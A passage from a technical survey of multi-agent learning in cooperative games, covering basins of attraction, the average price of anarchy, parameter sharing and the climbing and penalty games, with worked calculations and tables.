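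Witsenhausen also devised a way to rewrite such problems as static teams with independent observations. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) uses this method to prove that optimal rules exist for a class of them. The rewriting moves the link between action and observation into the cost, as an extra factor that follows a bell curve in the first controller's action. The resulting cost is not convex, so Radner's guarantee still does not apply.

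## Calculations of how often gradient learners reach the optimum

A convergence proof does not necessarily show which equilibrium the learners reach. In a small game, this can be calculated exactly. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting policies from which a learning rule ends there. If the players draw their starting policies at random, the probability of ending at an equilibrium is the share of starting policies in its basin.

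In the two-convention game, a starting point is a pair (p, q) in the unit square. Under gradient flow, which is gradient learning in the limit of very small steps, every start with p + q below 2/3 ends at B. These starts form a right triangle with two sides of length 2/3, so its area is 2/9. If both players draw their probabilities uniformly and independently, they end at B, the worse convention, about 22% of the time. Their average final payoff is 7/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 16/9.

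The average price of anarchy is the optimal payoff divided by this average payoff, or 2 ÷ (16/9) = 1.125. The ordinary price of anarchy is 2 when only pure equilibria are counted.

The two ratios can move in opposite directions. Suppose (A, A) has a payoff of w instead of 2. A player now shifts towards A whenever its partner plays A with probability above 1/(w + 1), so the boundary moves to p + q = 2/(w + 1) and the bad basin has area 2/(w + 1)².

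| Payoff w at (A, A) | Share of starts that end at B | Price of anarchy (pure equilibria) | Average price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.320 | 1.5 | 1.119 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 2 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 4 | 1.064 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 10 | 1.015 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 100 | 1.0002 |

The worst case gets steadily worse as w rises, but learners rarely reach it. The average ratio peaks at about 1.128 when w is near 1.78, then falls back towards 1.

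### Why the better of two conventions has the larger basin

The same calculation works for any two-by-two common-payoff game with two strict equilibria. Suppose the matching outcomes have payoffs a and b, with a > b, and the mismatches have payoffs c and d, both below b. The better equilibrium then has the larger product of deviation losses, so it is risk-dominant.

Under gradient flow the boundary between the basins is the line p + q = k, where

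k = (2b − c − d) / (a + b − c − d).

Because a is larger than b, k is below 1, so the bad basin, a triangle of area k²/2, covers less than half the square. The average price of anarchy is therefore below 2 as long as the worse convention has a payoff of at least zero. Players who both start by choosing A half the time always reach the better convention, because their probabilities add up to 1, which is more than k.

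The share of starts that reach the optimum can be only slightly more than half, though. If the payoff for a mismatch in the two-convention game is −10 instead of 0, k rises to 22/23 and 46% of uniform starts end at B. The payoffs for the two conventions are still 2 and 1, so the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is unchanged.

### Replicator dynamics and conserved quantities

The first calculations of this kind concerned a different learning rule. Under replicator dynamics, a model that came from evolutionary biology, the players of the two-convention game move according to

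dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 1) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3p − 1).

Natural gradient learning with softmax policies becomes replicator dynamics when the steps are very small. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2016) introduced the average price of anarchy and calculated it for several families of games.

Panageas and Piliouras first had to show that there is a final payoff to average. The usual potential argument proves only that learners get ever closer to a set of equilibria, and if those equilibria form a continuous range, the learners might drift along it forever. Panageas and Piliouras prove pointwise convergence, meaning that every path converges to a single point, for networks of two-player common-payoff games and for congestion games in which the cost of a resource rises linearly with the number of users. They also prove that the starting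 points that lead to unstable points have zero total volume, so only the stable equilibria count towards the average.

To find the boundary between basins, they look for a quantity that stays constant along every path. In the two-convention game, one such quantity is

p(1 − p)² / (q(1 − q)²).

It equals 1 at the mixed equilibrium, so it must equal 1 all along any path that ends there. Two curves satisfy this condition. One is the diagonal p = q, along which players move away from the mixed equilibrium. The other is the boundary:

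q = 1 − ½(p + √(p(4 − 3p))).

Panageas and Piliouras did this calculation for a stag hunt whose replicator paths are the same as those of the two-convention game. The larger basin has area (9 + 2√3π)/27, or about 0.736, compared with 0.778 under gradient flow. In the two-convention game the larger basin leads to A, so replicator learners end at B about 26% of the time and the average price of anarchy is 1.15.

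The difference comes from starting points such as p = 0.1 and q = 0.6. Under gradient flow, player 1 moves towards A slightly faster than player 2 moves away from it, and they end at A. Under replicator dynamics, the factor p(1 − p) slows player 1 because p is close to 0. Player 2 shifts to B before player 1 shifts to A, and they end at B.

For a general payoff w, the boundary has no simple formula, so Panageas and Piliouras enclose it between straight lines. They conclude that the average price of anarchy for the worst choice of w lies between 1.15 and 1.21. The ordinary price of anarchy is unbounded over the same family. Their lower bound for each w equals the gradient-flow value in the table above, because the gradient-flow triangle lies inside the replicator's bad basin.

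They also studied a star network, in which one central player plays the game with each of several neighbours. The average price of anarchy is at most 1.42 for any payoff w and any number of neighbours. The players on a star have separate payoffs, but they would follow exactly the same paths if each received the total payoff from all the links.

### When gradient flow does better

Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024) compared gradient flow and replicator dynamics in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*. They treated both as members of one family of learning rules, in which a parameter sets how much a player slows its changes to an action's probability as that probability nears 0 or 1. Gradient flow has no slowdown, replicator dynamics has some, and other members have more. Every rule in the family converges to a Nash equilibrium in almost all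 potential games.

The main theorem of Sakos and colleagues concerns symmetric two-by-two potential games with two strict equilibria. Gradient flow reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium at least as often as replicator dynamics if and only if that equilibrium is also risk-dominant. This is always true in a symmetric common-payoff game, so gradient flow does at least as well there. Where the players' payoffs differ, the risk-dominant equilibrium may be the one with lower payoffs, and then replicator dynamics reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium more often. Sakos and colleagues attribute the result to the shape of the boundary between the two basins of attraction, which is straight under gradient flow and curved under replicator dynamics, and say that a game-theoretic explanation is still missing.

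They also prove that gradient flow has an average price of anarchy of at most 2 in these symmetric games when the same equilibrium is dominant in both senses. This bound is tight, since the average approaches 2 when the basins are nearly equal in size and the worse equilibrium has a tiny payoff compared with the better one. If each kind of dominance favors a different equilibrium, the average price of anarchy has no upper bound.

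The comparison between rules depends on symmetry. Sakos and colleagues give an example in which both players receive 2 under one convention, 1 under the other, and 0 and −2 under the two mismatches. The basins in this game do not steadily grow or shrink as the slowdown increases, so the theorem's ranking does not apply.

Many practical learners take plain gradient steps on softmax weights. They slow down more than replicator dynamics does because the factor p(1 − p) enters twice. Repeating the boundary calculation numerically for the two-convention game gives them a bad basin of about 0.30, compared with 0.22 for gradient flow on the probabilities and 0.26 for natural gradients. Chen and colleagues saw the same ordering of natural and plain softmax gradients in their coordination experiment, which used a different task.

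### The trouble with ratios

Georgios Piliouras helped introduce the average price of anarchy but has since criticized it. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) raise two objections relevant to these calculations.

One objection is that the worst equilibrium may be unreachable. Textbooks prove that the price of anarchy in certain congestion games can be as high as 5/2 by constructing games that attain this value. In the standard constructions, the bad equilibrium survives only because every player is indifferent between two strategies. In a three-player example, the slightest shift by either of the others makes a player strictly prefer the better strategy. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the basins of these equilibria have zero volume under a broad class of smooth learning rules. The objection applies to the mixed equilibrium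 of the two-convention game, which raises the price of anarchy from 2 to 3 although almost no starting point leads to it. It doesn't apply to (B, B), which is strict and is reached from 2/9 of starting points.

The other objection is that the average ratio, like the ordinary one, depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every payoff in the two-convention game doesn't change the basins but lowers the average price of anarchy from 1.125 to about 1.02. If the designer instead records losses of 0.01 at (A, A), 1.01 at (B, B) and 2.01 for a mismatch, the learners behave as before, but their average loss is 0.232, which is 23 times the optimum. Piliouras and colleagues use a shift of this kind to construct congestion games whose basins stay fixed at 0.736 and 0.264 while the average price of anarchy can be made arbitrarily large.

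No adjustment to the ratio fixes this, because no choice of zero is more correct than any other unless the payoffs measure something like money or time. The bound of 2 from Sakos and colleagues has the same weakness. They first convert each game to a standard form that preserves the learning paths but not the payoffs, and the bound holds for the converted payoffs.

The objection does not apply to the basin shares or to the average shortfall as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst strict equilibria. In the two-convention game, that fraction is (2 − 16/9)/(2 − 1), which is again 2/9.

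Basin calculations also assume small steps, so they cannot reveal losses caused by large ones. Piliouras and colleagues analyse a large population that chooses between two identical roads, where the only equilibrium is an even split. If the learners take large enough steps, nearly everyone repeatedly switches roads at the same time. When delay grows with the square of the traffic, the average delay approaches four times the optimum as the steps get larger.

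### More actions

With many actions there are usually many equilibria, and learners rarely find the best one. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues, 2024) studies two players with K actions each, in games where every ranking of the K² outcomes is equally likely. The players take turns switching to the best action against the other's current one, rather than following gradients. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) shows that in common-payoff games this raises the payoff at every step until the players reach a pure equilibrium.

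An outcome is an equilibrium if it is the best of the 2K − 1 outcomes in its row and column, which happens with probability 1/(2K − 1). The average number of equilibria is therefore K²/(2K − 1), or about K/2. Collevecchio and colleagues find that, for large K, players reach each of the best equilibria from a share of starts close to e/K (e ≈ 2.718), and each of the worst from about 1/K. With 100 actions, these formulas give about 50 equilibria, and players starting at random reach the best one less than 3% of the time. On average, they reach roughly the 22nd best.

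Learners that rarely reach the optimum can still get a high payoff. Even the worst equilibrium typically ranks no lower than about K log K among the K² outcomes, or around 460th out of 10,000 when each player has 100 actions. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that outcome has a payoff of about 0.95.

Sakos and colleagues also found small losses in simulations of gradient flow. They generated 100 random games at each size up to 20 actions, with a positive payoff only when both players chose the same action, and ran gradient flow and replicator dynamics from 1,000 starting points each. With 20 actions, the average price of anarchy was 1.11 for gradient flow and 1.21 for replicator dynamics. These games have no penalties for a mismatch, unlike the two-action case, where penalties brought the chance of reaching the optimum close to one half.

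### Larger teams

The advantage of the better convention can also disappear as the team grows. Suppose N agents each receive 2 if all of them choose A, and otherwise each receive the fraction of agents who choose B. The only pure equilibria are everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B, and both are strict. Each agent receives 2 in the first and 1 in the second, so the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 2 at every team size.

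Let every agent start with the same probability p of choosing A. An agent that chooses A helps only if all N − 1 others do the same, which is worth 2p^(N − 1) on average. An agent that chooses B adds 1/N for certain. The gradient therefore points towards A only if 2p^(N − 1) is larger than 1/N, or

p > (1/(2N))^(1/(N − 1)).

The agents remain identical as they learn, so the team ends at A if it starts above this threshold and at B if it starts below it. Replicator dynamics has the same threshold.

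| Agents | Probability of A needed at the start | Chance of reaching A if the common start is uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 5% |

If the agents draw their starting probabilities independently and uniformly, large teams do far worse. In a team of ten, an agent moves towards A at the start only if the product of the other nine agents' probabilities of A is above 1/20, which has a chance of about 0.4%. If no agent meets this condition, all ten reduce their probability of A, every product falls further, and the team ends at B. At least one agent meets the condition in fewer than 4% of starts, so gradient flow reaches the optimum at most that often.

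The star network of Panageas and Piliouras keeps its bound of 1.42 with any number of players, so size alone does not make the optimum hard to reach. The central player earns something from each neighbour who matches, so its best action depends on the average of the neighbours' probabilities, and the average of many random draws stays close to one half. Large teams have difficulty reaching the optimum when success needs everyone at once, because the product of many such draws shrinks towards zero.

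### How learners really start

All these percentages depend on where learning begins. Panageas and Piliouras choose uniform starts to assume nothing about the players' initial beliefs, and note that their method works with any other distribution. Artificial agents seldom start from uniformly random points. Engineers often initialise a neural network so that its first action probabilities are nearly equal, so every agent starts close to one half.

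Under gradient flow, at least, an even start lies in the better convention's basin in every two-by-two common-payoff game with two strict equilibria, so starting near even play cuts the 22% failure rate in the two-convention game to almost zero. In the team game above, an even start leads to A with two or three agents, sits exactly on the threshold with four, and leads to B with five or more. If agents start near even play, a uniform distribution of starting points therefore underestimates how often a small team reaches the optimum and overestimates how often a large one does.

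The spread of the initial weights also affects how often learners reach the optimum, even when the game and learning rule stay the same. Suppose two natural-gradient learners play the two-convention game, and each draws the difference between its two softmax weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. With a very narrow distribution, almost every run ends at A. With a very wide one, each player starts out nearly certain of one action. Both are nearly certain of B a quarter of the time, and they stay there. They disagree half the time. The player that favours B then changes its weights twice as fast as the other, because matching on A pays twice as much, but the pair still ends at B if that player started more than twice as far from indifference. This happens in about 30% of disagreements, so the total failure rate is about 40%.

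The agents' starting points may also be correlated. Two copies of one trained agent begin with the same p, and if that p is uniform, they end at B a third of the time instead of 22%. In the ten-agent team, a common start raises the chance of success from under 4% to 28%.

For most games of practical size, nobody can compute the basins exactly. Sakos and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general and suggest estimating each basin's share by running the learning rule from many random starts. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those starts match the ones the agents will actually have.

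## Proofs about teams whose members share one policy

In the proofs so far, each gradient learner adjusted its own policy, but many teams have only one policy to adjust. A company that sells thousands of self-driving taxis installs the same program in all of them, and engineers who train simulated agents often train one neural network and give every agent a copy. The second practice is called parameter sharing, and *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces it to work by Tan in 1993. Every agent's experience then improves the same policy, and the search is much smaller. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions, but only three in which all ten do the same thing. Sharing also often works well in practice. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), agents with shared weights won more often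 than agents with separate networks on all ten StarCraft maps compared.

Agents with a shared policy can still act differently, because they may see different things and they randomise separately. But agents that see the same thing have the same probability of choosing any given action. This rules out some joint strategies, and the team optimum may be one of them.

### Which players are interchangeable

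Emmons and colleagues use a game's symmetries to define which players are interchangeable. In a common-payoff game, a symmetry is a reordering of the players that never changes the payoff. Swapping the players is a symmetry of the two-convention game, because (A, B) and (B, A) both have a payoff of 0. A game is totally symmetric if every reordering of its players is a symmetry.

Other games have only some symmetries, and the designer can then choose how much to share. In one example from Emmons and colleagues, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each beside a group of guests. Each robot holds either food or drink, and each group can reach the robot at its own corner and the two at the neighbouring corners. A group contributes 2 to the payoff if it can reach both food and drink, 1 if it can reach only drink, and 0 if it can reach no drink. Rotating the square leaves the game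 unchanged, so all four robots could share a policy. Under the best such policy, each robot holds drink with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.59, and the team earns about 6.6. If only robots at opposite corners share a policy, one pair can always hold food and the other drink, which earns the team the maximum of 8.

Even agents with different jobs can be symmetric if somebody has to program them before knowing which agent will get which job. Each agent's policy then has to cover every job. If all agents have the same chance of ending up in each job, swapping two agents' policies leaves the expected payoff unchanged. Emmons and colleagues call this the veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls.

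They illustrate it with two robots that find a resource only one of them can use. Each robot is equally likely to have high need, which makes the resource worth 6 to that robot, or low need, which makes it worth 4. Each knows only its own need. If both act cautiously, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one acts aggressively, that one gets it, and if both do, they destroy it. The best shared plan is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive one time in six when need is high, which earns about 5.04 on average. (Emmons and colleagues print 4.28 because they count every outcome with two cautious robots as worth 4.) The team would average 5.25 if robot 1 were aggressive exactly when its need was high and robot 2 were always cautious, but a shared plan cannot treat the two robots differently.

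### Why a locally best shared policy is an equilibrium

The main theorem of Emmons and colleagues is that any policy that is locally optimal among shared policies is a Nash equilibrium. Locally optimal here means that no small change made by all the sharing players together raises the payoff. At a Nash equilibrium, no single player can gain by changing alone, even by switching to a completely different strategy.

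The proof shows that if one player could gain alone, all of them could gain by making a small change together. Suppose all n players in a totally symmetric game use strategy x, and one player would gain g by switching to action a. Now let every player choose a with a small extra probability ε and follow x otherwise. There are three cases:

- With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, nobody switches and the expected payoff is unchanged.
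- With probability nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, exactly one player switches. By symmetry it doesn't matter which one, so the expected payoff rises by g.
- With probability at most n(n − 1)ε²/2, two or more players switch. The payoff may then fall, but by no more than some fixed amount L.

The expected payoff therefore changes by at least

nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹g − ½n(n − 1)ε²L.

The gain is roughly proportional to ε and the possible loss to ε², so the gain exceeds the loss when ε is small enough. With ten players and an ε of 0.001, a switch by exactly one player is about 220 times as likely as a switch by two or more. The small shared change therefore raises the payoff, so x was not a local optimum. If only some of the players share a policy, the same argument applies to that group with the other players' policies held fixed.

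The gradients lead to the same conclusion. When all n players change their policy in the same way, the slope of the payoff is n times what it would be if one player changed alone. So if no change to the shared policy increases the payoff to first order, no change by a single player does either. This holds at every stationary point, not only at local optima. For two players, *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (Ghosh and Hollender, 2024) shows that the symmetric equilibria are exactly the stationary points of the shared payoff.

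McLennan (1998) had already proved part of this result for juries whose members want the same verdict but hold different information. McLennan showed that if sincere voting makes the group more accurate than any one member, some Nash equilibrium does too, and in symmetric settings that equilibrium can be symmetric. Emmons and colleagues extend the guarantee to local optima, which gradient methods usually find. The guarantee also applies to each team separately when several teams compete, and *DelAC* (2026) gives a method for computing equilibria in that case.

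The theorem also implies that once engineers have trained a shared policy to a local optimum, they cannot raise the payoff by retraining one agent while the others stay fixed. They have to change at least two agents.

The guarantee weakens gradually when its assumptions are slightly wrong. If each player's payoffs differ from the common payoff by at most ε, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating, because the new action may pay up to ε more than the common payoff and the old one up to ε less. Training may also stop near a local optimum. If the joint policy is within total variation distance δ of that optimum, meaning that the probabilities the two give to any event differ by at most δ, no player can gain more than 4δ times the largest absolute payoff by deviating.

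### Two taxis that should split up

A shared policy can be an equilibrium and still earn much less than the team optimum. In the main example of Emmons and colleagues, two taxis each choose whether to serve people going home or people going to work. The team receives 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they make the same choice. If they drive to work with probabilities p and q, the expected payoff is

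V = 1 + p + q − 2pq.

With a shared policy, p equals q and the payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p). The taxis do best by each flipping a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. This is an equilibrium, as the theorem requires, since a taxi whose partner flips a coin earns 1.5 on average wherever it goes.

Suppose the taxis learn separately instead. The slopes are 1 − 2q for the first and 1 − 2p for the second, so away from the edges a gradient step of size η multiplies the difference p − q by 1 + 2η. If η is 0.1 and the taxis start at p = 0.60 and q = 0.55, one step takes them to 0.59 and 0.53, and the next to about 0.58 and 0.51. The gap grows by a fifth at each step until the first taxi always drives to work and the second always drives home, which earns them 2. With small steps, whenever p and q start out different, the taxi with the higher initial probability of driving to work ends up always going there,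 and the other always drives home.

If p and q are exactly equal, the separate learners receive equal gradients, stay equal and end at the coin flip. The coin flip is a saddle, and any small difference between the taxis pushes them away from it, but taxis that share a policy always have equal p and q.

Both methods are proven to reach an equilibrium, so the proofs don't favor either one. The choice depends on whether the best outcome requires agents to behave differently. It doesn't in the two-convention game, so agents that share a policy can still reach the best outcome. In the ten-agent game where everyone must choose A, a common starting point raised the chance of success from under 4% to 28%. The taxis do need to behave differently, and sharing a policy reduces their payoff to three quarters of the optimum.

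The loss from sharing a policy can be much larger in bigger teams. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an even number n of agents that each choose 0 or 1. The team receives 1 if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. Under the best shared policy, each agent again flips a fair coin, and the team succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ. For ten agents that is about 0.002, while agents with separate policies could receive 1 every time.

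*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) shows which rewards favour specialists when agents divide their effort among several tasks. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, each task's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it, and the team receives the lower of the two scores. Identical agents earn at most 1/2, by splitting their effort evenly, while two specialists earn 1. If a task's score is the average effort instead, specialists also earn 1/2, so they have no advantage. More generally, identical agents do as well as any others if spreading effort evenly among agents raises a task's score, but they usually do worse if concentrating effort in a few agents raises it.

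Engineers can often keep the shared network and avoid most of this loss by including each agent's label in the network's input. A network that receives "taxi 1" or "taxi 2" can learn to send the first to work and the second home. Letting agents observe one another can have a similar effect. Amir and colleagues found that the advantage of separate networks disappeared as agents with shared weights observed more of their teammates.

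### Ten robots that should not try

The best shared policy can earn a lower reward than the team would get by assigning its members different actions. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose a, b or c. The team receives 1 if all ten choose a, 1 + ε if exactly one chooses b and the other nine c, and 0 otherwise. Robots that share a policy can produce the second pattern only by chance. They are most likely to do so if each chooses b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, which succeeds with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Always choosing a is therefore the best shared policy unless ε is above about 1.58.

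Small changes that differ from robot to robot also fail to improve on this policy. If each robot deviates from a with a small probability δ, the team loses about 10δ, and it can earn 1 + ε only if all ten deviate at once, which has probability δ¹⁰.

A gradient learner may not find the simple policy, though. Suppose the shared policy starts with equal probabilities and ε is small. A robot that chooses b completes the second pattern only if the other nine all choose c. A robot that chooses c completes it if exactly one of the other nine chooses b, which is nine times as likely. The gradient therefore raises the probability of c, and the policy settles at choosing b with probability 0.1 and c with probability 0.9, earning about 0.39. This is also a local optimum among shared policies, so by the theorem it is an equilibrium. Ten separate learners that start near equal probabilities, with slight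 differences between them, drift the same way at first. Then one specialises in b and the others in c, and they earn 1 + ε.

### When small joint changes raise the payoff

The coin-flipping taxis and the robots that always choose a are both at equilibria, but only the robots' policy is still locally optimal when the agents can change their policies independently. If one taxi raises its probability of driving to work by t and the other lowers its own by t, the payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + 2t². More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, in a non-degenerate common-payoff game, a locally optimal shared policy is also locally optimal among all joint policies if and only if it is deterministic.

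Roughly, non-degenerate means that at a deterministic equilibrium, at most one player is indifferent between its action and another. At a mixed equilibrium, it means that some combination of the actions players randomise over would change what another player prefers.

Suppose first that the policy is deterministic. A lone deviation then lowers the payoff for every player except perhaps one. A joint deviation might raise the payoff. But when the changes in probability are small, two players deviate together far less often than one deviates alone, so the losses from lone deviations outweigh any gains from joint ones.

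If the policy is mixed, each player is indifferent among the actions it uses. Emmons and colleagues look for the smallest group of players that can change the expected payoff by jointly choosing among those actions. Some joint choice by that group must give a higher payoff than the current average. If each member slightly raises the probability of its own action in that choice, the expected payoff rises, because changes by fewer members have no effect. In the taxi example, the group consists of both taxis.

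Another of their examples shows that the theorem needs non-degeneracy. Two players each choose a, b or c. They receive 1 if either chooses a, 1 + ε if one chooses b and the other c, and −10 if both choose b or both choose c. For small ε, the best shared policy is deterministic: always choose a. But each player is indifferent among the three actions, because a partner who chooses a guarantees a payoff of 1. If one player shifts a little probability from a to b and the other shifts a little from a to c, they earn more than 1 on average.

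Instability of this kind can help a team or hurt it, depending on how the agents adjust. If separate copies keep learning in small steps, the taxis split up and earn 2. But they may do worse if both react fully at the same moment. Because each taxi was indifferent before, even the slightest private reason to prefer work will send both there, and the team's payoff will fall from 1.5 to 1.

Emmons and colleagues measured this effect in random games whose best shared policies were mixed. They changed the players' payoffs by vanishingly small amounts, chosen to do the most harm, and let every player switch to a best response at once. The expected payoff fell by 56% to 90% on average, depending on the size of the game, and generally fell further in larger teams. This is a deliberately bad case, and gradient learners with small steps would not switch straight to a best response.

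### How common the instability is

To see how often the best shared policy is mixed, Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a program that generates test games. They varied the number of players and the number of actions from 2 to 5 and drew 100 games at each of the 16 settings. In the "random" games, each combination of actions had a payoff drawn uniformly between −100 and 100, and the payoff did not depend on which player chose which action. In the "coordination" games, outcomes where everyone chose the same action had payoffs between 0 and 100, and all others had payoffs between −100 and 0.

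They searched for the best shared policy in each game 20 times, each time from a random start. Ten searches used sequential least squares programming, a standard local search method, and ten used replicator dynamics.

| | Random games | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|
| Best known shared policy is mixed, and so unstable | 36–60% | 0% |
| A single run finds the best known policy | 30–93% | 24–59% |
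| The best of ten runs finds it | 87–100% | 90–100% |

A hand calculation agrees with the lower end of the first row. With two players and two actions, the best shared policy is mixed exactly when choosing different actions gives a higher payoff than either way of choosing the same action. If the three payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution, this happens a third of the time. Emmons and colleagues found it in 36 of 100 games.

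Coordination games have no instability, but single runs more often miss the best policy. Each action is a convention that everyone can follow, so a game with five actions has five local optima, and a single run found the best one only about a quarter to a third of the time. Restarting helps in both kinds of game. Computing the true optimum is NP-hard, so Emmons and colleagues compared each of 20 runs with the best of those 20. This somewhat inflates the success rates, because even if every run missed the optimum, at least one still counted as a success.

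The rates also depend on how the games arise. Few designers draw payoffs at random. A task in which everyone should do the same thing is much more like a coordination game than a game with random payoffs, and a task that needs a division of labour is like the taxi game.

### What changes with neural networks

A local optimum in a network's weights need not be an equilibrium, whether the agents learn separately or share the weights. The proof of the first theorem relies on shifting a little probability onto one action while keeping the other actions' probabilities in proportion, and a network may have no setting of its weights that produces this change. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a policy that picks a number from a bell curve. Moving the curve's centre shifts all of its probability, so the policy cannot make one distant number slightly more likely and otherwise stay the same.

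The theorem is also harder to apply to tasks that last many steps, because it treats a complete plan for the whole task as one action. A small shift then means following a different plan from start to finish with probability ε, whereas most networks randomise afresh at every step. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done can produce the same behaviour either way, but an agent that forgets may not be able to. Emmons and colleagues add that engineers often cannot tell how close a trained policy is to a local optimum, so they cannot tell how much of the guarantee applies.

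### Interchangeable actions

The symmetries above reorder the players but don't rename their actions. Emmons and colleagues conjectured that their results would extend to symmetries that also rename actions. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves such an extension. In any common-payoff game, the equilibria that treat interchangeable players and actions alike are the stationary points of the payoff over strategies that treat them alike.

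Their example is a game in which two players each name a colour. They receive 12 if both name yellow, both name blue or both name green, 10 if both name red, and 0 if their colours differ. Nothing distinguishes the three better colours, so two strangers have no way to agree on one. If they spread their choices evenly over the three, they match a third of the time and earn 4 on average. If they choose red, they earn 10, which is the best they can do while treating yellow, blue and green alike. This problem arises when separately built agents meet for the first time. Copies of one program avoid it because the programmer can specify yellow. If the same two players meet repeatedly, they can choose randomly among the three until they match, then keep that colour, which earns them 12 per round in the long run.

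Requiring symmetry can also make an equilibrium harder to compute. Without this requirement, a planner only has to find the largest entry in the payoff table, which is always an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding a symmetric equilibrium to high precision is CLS-complete, which means it is as hard as finding the points where gradient descent on a smooth function can stop. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this in general. Their proof of hardness uses five players, and Ghosh and Hollender show that two are enough. Both results are about high precision, and when a rougher answer will do, gradient descent finds an ε-equilibrium for two players in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε.

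### Forgetful players as teams

A single player who forgets its past resembles a team with a shared policy. Game theorists have long treated such a player as a team of separate selves, an approach that *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) credits to Harold Kuhn in 1953. If the player cannot tell some decisions apart, the selves facing them must all choose actions with the same probabilities.

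*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a player chooses up to three times whether to stop, without remembering earlier choices. Stopping at the third opportunity pays 10, never stopping pays 1, and stopping earlier pays 0. The player cannot plan to stop at the third opportunity because it cannot tell which opportunity it is facing. If it continues with probability c each time, its expected payoff is 10c²(1 − c) + c³. The best value of c is 20/27, about 0.74, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.83. Always continuing pays only 1, so here too the best shared policy is mixed.

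Finding the best policy for a forgetful player is NP-hard in general, so Tewolde and colleagues used 61 test problems to compare methods that look for stationary points instead. Regret matching, which gives more probability to actions that would have done better so far, was typically orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. Its payoffs were also at least as high, and often higher. But a stationary point can be a poor policy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out that a player's selves can miscoordinate just as teammates do, and that the resulting equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the player's best plan.

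## Experiments in small matrix games

Gradient learners that start near even play reach the better convention in any two-by-two common-payoff game with two strict equilibria. A third action can remove this advantage. Claus and Boutilier designed two three-action games that show how, and researchers still test learning rules on them. One is the climbing game:

| | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b | Player 2 chooses c |
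|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 1 chooses c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team optimum is (a, a). The outcome (b, b) is also an equilibrium, because if only one player switches actions, that player gets at most 6. Action c is safe because its payoff is never below 0.

The other is the penalty game, in which k is zero or negative:

| | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b | Player 2 chooses c |
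|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses a | 10 | 0 | k |
| Player 1 chooses b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses c | k | 0 | 10 |

It has two optima, (a, a) and (c, c), and a poor equilibrium at (b, b).

### Why the safe action looks best

Suppose player 2 has only just started to learn the climbing game and picks each action a third of the time. Player 1's average payoffs are then

- a: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
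- b: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67.

In their survey of learning rules for teams, *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) give player 2's average payoffs against a random player 1 as −6.33 for a, −7.67 for b and 3.67 for c. Both players turn to c because a, their part of the optimum, looks far worse.

The learners eventually leave (c, c) because it is not an equilibrium. If player 2 always picks c, player 1 gets 6 from b and only 5 from c. But player 1 loses 30 by choosing b whenever player 2 tries a. If player 2 tries a and b equally often, b becomes better than c for player 1 only when player 2 tries each less than 4% of the time. Once experimentation falls below that level, player 1 switches to b. Player 2's best reply is then also b, so the pair ends at (b, b), with a payoff of 7.

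To get from there to 11, both players have to switch to a at nearly the same time. If only one switches, the payoff drops by 37. When the partner picks only a or b, a is better than b only if the partner picks a more than 47% of the time.

In the penalty game, a and c each average (10 + k)/3 against a random partner and b averages 2/3, so b looks best when k is below −8.

Both games show relative overgeneralization, in which players prefer an action that does tolerably with many partner actions to one that does best with the right partner action. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) gives an example without penalties. The payoff is 10 for (a, a), 5 for (b, b), 7 for (c, c), 6 for a mix of b and c, and 0 for a with anything else. Against a random partner, a averages 3.33, b 3.67 and c 4.33, so the action needed for the best joint payoff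 has the lowest average.

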